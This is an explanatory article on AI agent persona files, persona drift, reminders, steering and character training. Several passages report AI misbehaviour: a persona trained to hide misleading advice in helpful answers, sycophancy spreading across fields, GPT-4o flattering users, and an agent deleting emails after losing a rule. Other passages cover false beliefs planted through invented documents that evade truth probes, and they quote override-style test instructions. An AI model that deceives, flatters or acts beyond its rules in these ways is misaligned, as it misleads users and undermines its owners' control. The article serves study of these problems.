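In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, stopped answering as Paul. When its user greeted it on the chat service Discord, it spoke of Paul as someone else and claimed that it couldn't send messages there. It had just received a series of heartbeats, automatic messages that prompt an agent to check whether anything needs doing. The failure never occurred in 46 attempts to reproduce it with the persona in the system prompt on every turn, including one that replayed the original conversation word for word. This counted against Fraile Navarro's first suspicion, that the repetitive heartbeat exchanges had displaced the persona.

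The fault was in this version of OpenClaw, which added the persona to the system prompt when it started a session but not when it resumed one. In one test, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters on the first turn to 27,478 on the second, while the conversation history remained complete. Fraile Navarro then reproduced the fault deliberately, counting a session as a failure if the agent disowned Paul, didn't recognise the chat channel or sent the user a heartbeat code.

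| Persona in the system prompt | Before the user's message | Result |
|---|---|---|
| On every turn | 1 to 15 heartbeats | 0 of 20 sessions failed |
| On the first turn only | 1 to 15 heartbeats | 37 of 40 sessions failed |
| On the first turn only | A conversation with a person, rich in details of Paul | 0 of 20 agents disowned Paul |
| Absent, then restored for the user's message | Heartbeats | The persona returned in 10 of 10 sessions |

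One heartbeat weakened the persona as much as fifteen did, which counts against dilution as the cause. After the persona text was removed, an earlier conversation in which the agent had been Paul could keep the persona going, but a single impersonal message was usually enough to end it. The agents then went back to calling themselves Claude, so the default assistant character had replaced the persona.

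Sometimes the change showed only when an agent was asked who it was. When the user's message didn't mention Paul by name, none of ten agents said anything odd, but all ten identified themselves as Claude when asked. Contradicting an agent that had disowned Paul restored normal conversation in 13 of 37 sessions. But when Fraile Navarro asked 18 such recovered agents who was speaking, only one answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents whose system prompt still contained the persona. (Fraile Navarro revised the scoring after the coders disagreed. The original results were similar, at 0 of 18 and 15 of 17.) Asking an agent who it is gives a quick check on whether a persona file is still loaded, though it is a poor test of conduct.

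If Wren's SOUL.md went missing in this way, Wren would also lose the line about keeping customers' details out of group chats, which may matter more to an owner than the name. OpenClaw's developers have since made reloading on every turn the default, although the old behaviour is still available as a legacy mode.

### Position and content

Fraile Navarro concludes that a model can have information about a persona in its context without speaking as that persona. Paul's name and earlier replies were still in the conversation, but the harness's own system prompt and the model's default character overrode them. The persona depended on its system-level text, since restoring that text brought Paul back even mid-conversation.

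However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of position, because only traces of the persona text remained in the context; the full text wasn't moved from the system prompt to a less privileged place. Separating position from content would require sending the complete persona as a user message on every turn, much as Claude Code does with CLAUDE.md, and checking whether the Paul persona persisted through the heartbeats.

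Ding and colleagues came closer to such a comparison by testing a reminder of the default assistant's identity. In four Claude models, the reminder scored 0.15 to 0.43 points higher as a recent user message than in the system prompt, although the recent version also included a short demonstration. So the system prompt is not always the most influential place for an instruction, even though models are trained to give it priority when instructions conflict. The system prompt's main advantage for Paul may have been reliability, because the harness sends it with every call, whatever the last message was about. All of Fraile Navarro's results come from one model in one kind of harness, and other models may be more or less likely to keep a persona.

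### Reminders

If the file is still in the context but has lost influence, repeating it helps noticeably in practice. In the toy model, though, a second copy would raise the file's share of attention only from 0.5% to 1%, so repetition should do very little unless models give recent text a higher score.

Leins and colleagues ran 1,200 conversations in which a model played a student with ADHD (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder) telling a friend about the school day. They used GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models. After every four messages, four LLM judges rated the student's latest behaviour on a clinical scale from 0 to 54. The researchers tried sending the model three kinds of message: a two-sentence reminder to follow the persona, the complete persona again, and a monitoring model's correction of particular behaviours. They sent the reminder and the complete persona either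 on a fixed schedule or whenever the score had moved too far from its starting level, but sent corrections only when the score had moved too far.

| Message to the model | When | Score after 4 messages | Score after 28 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | 19.9 |
| Short reminder | Fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 16.0 |
| Short reminder | After drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 16.0 |
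| Complete persona | Fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 13.1 |
| Complete persona | After drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 13.3 |
| Specific correction | After drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 7.7 |

Leins and colleagues report that short reminders slowed the decline by 22% to 27%, the complete persona by 35% to 38%, and specific corrections by 87%. These figures cover only the period after the eighth message, when the reminders could begin to work. By then, the persona had lost about 8 points. Over the whole conversation, short reminders reduced the loss by a fifth, the complete persona by about a third, and specific corrections by 61%.

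Waiting for a model to drift before reminding it had no clear advantage over reminding it on a fixed schedule. It also took more reminders, typically four or five instead of three, because the models drifted so often. Someone without a monitoring system can therefore repeat the file at regular intervals.

The specific corrections probably did better in this test than they would elsewhere, because the monitor saw the judges' ratings for all 18 items on the scale and wrote its corrections to restore those ratings, which were also the measure of success. Some of the decline may also be natural, since a real student might mention fewer difficulties once the conversation had moved on. Still, the idea is easy to copy. If Wren's answers have grown long, "Your last replies ran to eight sentences; keep to three" is likely to work better than "Remember your persona."

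### Re-anchoring and starting again

Ding and colleagues tested a stronger reminder, which they call an anchor. It is an exchange of about 78 tokens, containing a statement that the model is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, followed by an example of a brief answer. Inserting it once into sessions with Claude Sonnet 5 raised the average score for the default manner from 1.54 to 2.91 out of 3. The effect was still strong about 100 messages later. Stating the same instruction twice, at the start of the context and just before the question, gave a slightly higher score of 2.99.

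About a third of the anchor's gain had nothing to do with identity, since an exchange of the same shape about converting kilometres to metres raised the score to 2.00. Any short, orderly exchange apparently brings a model partway back to its usual manner. The anchor also nearly dictates the answers, because a model that has just been told it has no aesthetic preferences can repeat that when asked about beautiful code. Nobody has shown that a similar anchor would make Wren act on her file in situations the anchor doesn't mention.

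Reminders protect less well when a single lapse matters. After compaction dropped a rule about deleting emails, Wang and colleagues repeated it in the next message. The agent still deleted some emails in 13 of 100 sessions, down from 30 without the reminder.

The simplest remedy is to start a new session. The harness then loads the file into an almost empty context, without the conversation that led the model to drift from it. The agent loses everything else it had learned too, apart from any notes it saved, so this suits the baker's separate questions better than a long programming job. The benefit may also be brief. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from almost no drift to its usual level between the fifth and the twenty-fifth step of a coding session, and an agent can take that many steps in a few minutes.

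## Files compared with training

Reloading a file restores a persona only until the next long session or failed load, while a character trained into the weights needs no reloading. In tests on three small models, trained characters were also harder to break than the same characters in a system prompt. Yet in Personascope, a two-sentence prompt affected GPT-4.1 at least as deeply as plain fine-tuning did. Activation steering is a third way to change a model's character, and the clearest difference among the three methods is what they require from the user.

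| | Instruction file | Activation steering | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it requires | A text editor | Access to the activations while the model runs | Examples, computing power, and the weights or a vendor's training service |
| Cost of each call | The file's tokens | Almost nothing | Nothing extra, or a small set of added weights |
| How to inspect it | Read the file | Test the model | Read the training data and test the model |
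| How to undo it | Delete the file and start a new session | Stop adding the vector | Go back to the old weights |

In *An Introduction to Character Training*, Lambert ranks prompting lowest in both effect and effort, steering next, and training highest. He says prompting gets "shockingly far" but isn't stable. The evidence mostly supports him on stability, but prompting often has a stronger effect than steering.

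### Fifty behaviours

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) compared prompting with steering on 50 behaviours. They gave one-line prompts ("You are" plus a description) to both GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 8B but steered only Llama, so the fair comparison is between prompted Llama and steered Llama. They also list fine-tuning among their methods but report no results for it. GPT-4.1 judged how strongly the behaviour showed, and these are the average scores out of 100.

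| Kind of behaviour | Example | Llama, prompted | Llama, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Extraversion | 87.9 | 90.8 |
| Misaligned behaviour | Deception | 69.4 | 71.3 |
| Stock characters | Pirate | 88.7 | 67.1 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie | 89.1 | 51.4 |

For the fifth kind, style and format, steering produced double spacing well but was often worse than a prompt at producing capital letters.

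Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a model's disposition but can't supply the knowledge a character needs. A "Marie Curie" vector might make the model sound like a scientist without leading it to mention anything Curie did. Their conclusion is plausible, but they used the simplest kind of steering, which adds the same vector at a single layer. Heyman and Vandeputte's more elaborate steering method matched prompts on three traits, and nobody has tried it on public figures.

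Even the near-tie on personality makes steering look better than it was, because an answer can be very extraverted without answering the question. Across all the behaviours, steered answers scored 44.0 for relevance to the question, compared with about 80 for prompted ones, and 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88.

### From a constitution to training data

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version of a method that AI companies use to give their models a character in *Open Character Training*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B to adopt 11 personas, including sarcastic, loving and remorseful ones, and a "misaligned" one that hides bad advice in helpful answers.

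Each persona starts as a constitution, a handwritten list of about ten statements in the first person. One from the humorous persona begins "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". The list would work perfectly well as a SOUL.md, and the first stage of training uses it as one. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, reads the constitution in its system prompt and answers a set of questions in character. The small model answers the same questions without the constitution. For Wren, a pair might look like this:

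```
Question:   When should I take the butter out for tomorrow's croissants?
Preferred:  Tonight, unless you enjoy hammering it.
Rejected:   Great question! Butter temperature is key to good croissants...
```

The small model then learns from these pairs through direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Let c be the amount by which training has raised the log probability of the preferred answer, and r the same for the rejected one. The main part of the quantity that training reduces is

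−log σ(0.1 × (c − r)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

At the start, c and r are both zero and the result is 0.69. The result falls to 0.31 when c − r reaches 10. Maiya and colleagues add two more terms that keep the training stable.

In the second stage, the small model generates 10,000 reflections on its character, such as a letter to an earlier version of itself, and 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself, then trains on them. The constitution doesn't appear in the training examples of either stage, so the model learns to behave as though the text were there.

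### Telling the model to drop the character

Maiya and colleagues tested how firmly models kept their assigned personas. They gave each model 500 ordinary requests with one of eight added instructions, such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." A classifier predicted from each answer which of the 11 personas the model had been given. Prompted models often reverted to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering preserved the personas much better than prompting in Llama and Gemma, but did poorly in Qwen. Full character training gave the best average result across the three models.

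A second test resembles a conversation in which the persona disappears partway through. The original model wrote the first reply in its usual manner, and the trained model then answered "Tell me more". The classifier's F1 score, which is 1 when it identifies every persona correctly, was 0.95 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.95 for Gemma. After only the first stage of training, the scores were 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84. The researchers did not run this test on prompted models.

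The eight instructions favour training over prompting. "Ignore any previous stylistic instructions" directly cancels a system prompt, but a trained model has no earlier instruction to ignore. Another asks the model to respond in the way that feels most like itself, which for a model trained to be sarcastic presumably means sarcasm. The test does show whether training changed the default character, which is what Maiya and colleagues wanted to know. It also shows a drawback of training. One of the instructions asks for the style of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, and a user who asks for that may well want it, so a model that keeps its trained character would not be giving them what they asked for.

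The trained models also had the advantage of learning from a larger model's answers, while the prompted ones had to work out from the constitution how a sarcastic assistant would talk. This may help explain why a judge found the trained answers more coherent than the prompted ones in 89% of comparisons for Llama and 93% for Qwen. For Gemma, the figure was 56.5%, with a standard error of 6.2 points, so the two were roughly tied.

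The study mostly measured the models' manner. When someone asked where to buy steroids, the sarcastic, caring, casual, protective and poetic versions of Llama all declined to help, each in its own style. The training's effects may also hold in fewer settings than the chat tests suggest. *Character trained models can struggle to generalise* tested the same released models outside ordinary chat, for example as agents, and found that the trained character can carry over poorly.

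### Why a short prompt matched fine-tuning elsewhere

Berczi and colleagues measured a depth of 0.99 for GPT-4.1 as Voldemort with a system prompt and 0.72 with plain fine-tuning. This looks like the opposite result, but the two studies differ in at least four ways.

| | Open Character Training | Personascope |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 4 to 8 billion weights | GPT-4.1 |
| Character | A manner described in about ten statements | A famous villain or dictator |
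| Training | Preference pairs, then the model's own reflections | Plain fine-tuning |
| Test | The manner of ordinary answers after an instruction to drop it | Mostly questions about identity |

Model size probably matters, since larger models tend to follow system prompts better, but it can't be the whole explanation. Claude Haiku 4.5 is far more capable than Llama 3.1 8B, yet it mostly kept presenting itself as an assistant when given a persona prompt.

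A famous character needs less description in a prompt. Voldemort appears throughout the text that models learn from, so two sentences are enough to identify him. Bas and Novak's results support this, because even the small Llama scored 89.1 on public figures with a single line, although it was under no pressure to stop playing the role.

Both tests ask the model to step out of character, so they are more alike than they seem. GPT-4.1 almost certainly refused nearly every time, given its score of 0.99. But a model can keep a persona's name more easily than the rest of the persona, as Llama's performance as Darwin showed.

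The training recipe also matters. Maiya and colleagues got clearly better results from two stages than from one, so a more thorough recipe might have raised the fine-tuned Voldemort's score well above 0.72. The model and the recipe seem the most likely causes of the disagreement, though no study has varied them one at a time. The easiest check would be to give GPT-4.1 a persona in its system prompt and add the eight instructions to ordinary requests.

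### Facts in a prompt and facts in the weights

False facts planted by a prompt and by training also hold up differently under pressure. Slocum and colleagues planted false facts with a system prompt and also by fine-tuning on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, that treated the fact as true. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages because otherwise the model tended to bring up the fact when answering unrelated questions.

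When someone argued, models generally kept asserting the trained facts but not the prompted ones. A model that had learned from the documents that cakes bake at 450°F kept saying so after being told to reason from first principles, and trained models sometimes tried to persuade their opponent in a debate. Letting a trained reasoning model reason for longer made almost no difference. However, models taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

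A standard truth probe on the model's activations classified most false facts as true, whether a prompt or training had planted them. A stricter probe, trained to separate planted falsehoods from truths, detected every false fact planted by a prompt. It missed only the most plausible of the false facts planted by training, mainly invented news events.

The standard probe's result seems to conflict with Sturgeon and colleagues' finding that a character's false beliefs still looked mostly false inside a prompted model. The prompts may explain the difference. Slocum and colleagues argued in their prompts that the claim was true, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues asked the model to play someone who believed it. If so, the fridge temperature would be more likely to look true inside the model after a line such as "Our fridge runs at 7°C" than after "You are a baker who thinks the fridge runs at 7°C",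 though nobody has compared the two directly.

### Persistence and side effects

Trained personas also seem to last longer within a session. *Point of Order* (2025) simulated public meetings and measured how recognisable each speaker was in early and late turns. The average change was 0.128 with prompts alone and 0.080 after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning reduced the change in 12 of 18 comparisons, which would happen by chance fairly often. The clearest difference was in one dataset, where prompted GPT speakers became much harder to recognise and the fine-tuned ones barely changed. Some fine-tuned speakers became easier to recognise as the meeting went on, probably because the growing transcript looked more like their training data.

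The drawback is that training can spread to subjects where nobody wants it. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five models of 7 to 14 billion weights on bad advice or flattery in one field and then tested them in others. If p is the share of answers that show the habit in the training field and q the share in another field, they found that

Φ⁻¹(q) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p)

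Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The constants α and β depend on the pair of fields but are roughly the same for different models. For sycophancy, α was close to 0 and β close to 1, so q was about equal to p. For example, a model that learned to flatter people in 60% of its answers about law would flatter them in about 60% of its answers about sport.

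Unsafe advice spread less readily, and the researchers could limit the spread further by training only the last three layers. When they trained on medical advice and tested on DIY, β was 0.37 for the last three layers and 0.63 for the first three. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the same line, so these changes reduced the spread only by weakening the habit.

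That training data was deliberately bad, and ordinary data seems to change a model much less. In *Objective Matters* (2026), fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics and similar tasks changed its scores for traits such as narcissism only modestly, and mostly within the margin of error.

Character training also had side effects. Maiya and colleagues report no notable loss of ability except in the misaligned persona, which lowered Llama's MMLU score from 67.4% to 53.9%. Under that persona's constitution, the model is meant to give misleading answers, so some loss was intended. But Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, also fell from 54.7% to 47.4% with the loving persona and to 47.9% with one devoted to human flourishing. Both drops are well beyond the margin of error.

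Files can have side effects too. Some personas, for example, made models worse at keeping to word limits. But an owner can delete the line that caused the problem, while removing an unwanted habit from the weights usually requires more training or a return to the old version.

### Moving a file into the weights

Developers can train a model to behave as it would with a file, so that it no longer needs the file. Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described an early method, context distillation, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Their long prompt of example conversations made a model more helpful, honest and harmless, but it took up part of a context window that was then very small. So they trained the model to make the same next-token predictions without the prompt as it made with it.

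The training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Suppose only two words could begin Wren's answer about the butter.

```
                            "Tonight"    "Great"
With the file                  80%         20%
Without it, before training    40%         60%
Without it, after training     75%         25%

gap before = 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.4)  + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.6)  = 0.33
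gap after  = 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.75) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.25) = 0.007
```

Zhang and Qi (2026), in *Skill-to-LoRA*, did something similar for skill files. They had a language model read a SKILL.md, generate requests that call for it, and answer them with the skill in its context. They then trained a second copy of the model to give those answers from the request alone. The copy's original weights stayed fixed, and training changed only a small LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter.

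An adapter is closely related to the matrix D, which reproduced a file's effect on one token. D was a column of numbers multiplied by a row. Each adapter here adds 16 such products to each weight matrix it changes. Unlike D, an adapter has to work for every token, so it can only approximate the file. Each adapter holds about 6 million numbers, or 0.022% of the model, and the harness can load a different one for each task.

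Zhang and Qi tested Qwen3.6-27B on 210 programming tasks that covered 21 skills.

| What the model had | Tasks solved | Tokens per step, compared with no skill |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 59 | – |
| The full SKILL.md | 54 | +13.4% |
| The adapter | 65 | −4.9% |

The adapter did better than the text on eight skills, worse on three and the same on ten. If we treat the 21 skills as independent observations, the 95% interval for its advantage runs from about −2 to 12 points. The adapter may therefore be no better than the text at solving tasks, but it probably isn't much worse, and it leaves more of the context window free.

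The text did not help the model here, so it is hard to say how faithfully the adapter copied it. On a skill about monitoring Python programs, the model solved seven of ten tasks without help, three with the text and three with the adapter, so the adapter may have reproduced the text's harmful effect. On a skill about financial risk, the model's score fell from five to one with the text but stayed at five with the adapter.

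Some of the adapter's gain may have little to do with the skill. In a test of mismatched skills, the model passed 46.7% of tasks with the correct adapter and 35.6% with the least suitable one, the same share as with the correct skill's text. However, a single adapter trained on all the skills did worse than the separate adapters on all six skills tested.

According to Zhang and Qi, adapters keep the usual workflow, such as which files to look at and what to check, but may lose rare cases and exact settings. Adapters are also hard to read or edit, and they never combined two of them in one task. For the allergen label, an adapter would probably learn to list the ingredients by weight, but it might be less reliable with the exact wording of "Made in a kitchen that handles nuts". If the baker moved to a nut-free kitchen, she could delete that line from SKILL.md in a few seconds, whereas an adapter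 would need new examples and more training.

### A constitution and a SOUL.md

Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude, which describes what Claude should value and how it should behave. It resembles a very long SOUL.md, and in late 2025 people called an earlier text of this kind Claude's "soul document". But Anthropic uses the constitution in training, so it shapes the model's weights before any conversation starts, whereas a SOUL.md affects the model only through the context.

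Anthropic introduced the first version in December 2022 as a list of principles. According to Lambert, the model criticised and revised its own answers against a principle, such as whether an answer encouraged violence, and the results became training data. The soul document was continuous prose about who Claude should be and why, and Anthropic confirmed that it had trained models on the document. A researcher had already recovered long passages by asking the model for them, so training had put some of the wording in the weights as well as the behaviour.

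Lambert points out that a constitution of this kind is used in training and doesn't guarantee the result. OpenAI's Model Spec, by contrast, describes the behaviour OpenAI wants from the finished model, so outsiders can check the model against it. A SOUL.md allows the same check, and its author can change the text the same day if the model falls short.

Whether a text is a persona file or training material depends on how people use it, and the same text can be both, as it was in Open Character Training. If the baker pasted Claude's constitution into Wren's SOUL.md and ran Wren on another company's model, the constitution would be a persona file, with all the usual limits. If she ran Wren on Claude, Claude would keep its trained character even after she deleted the file.

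### A system prompt against a trained fault

After an update in April 2025, GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, began flattering users and encouraging bad ideas. OpenAI tried to use written instructions to correct this fault, which was in the model's weights. Lambert attributes the fault to tuning on users' thumbs-up ratings and notes that OpenAI's tests before release had not caught it.

OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the harm quickly, and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day, according to the account it published on 2 May. Willison published a comparison showing that the old prompt included an instruction to match the user's "vibe", while the new one included instructions to be direct and avoid flattery. The old instruction may have worsened a fault that came from training, much as an instruction to reflect the tone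 of a post did for Grok.

OpenAI said the new prompt dealt with much of the problem but gave no figures, and the rollback followed so soon that outsiders had little chance to measure the prompt's effect by itself. OpenAI could change the prompt quickly while it prepared the rollback, but it evidently didn't think the prompt was enough. An owner who finds a similar fault in her agent's model can't restore the old weights, but she can add a line to SOUL.md and test whether it works, or run the agent on a different model.
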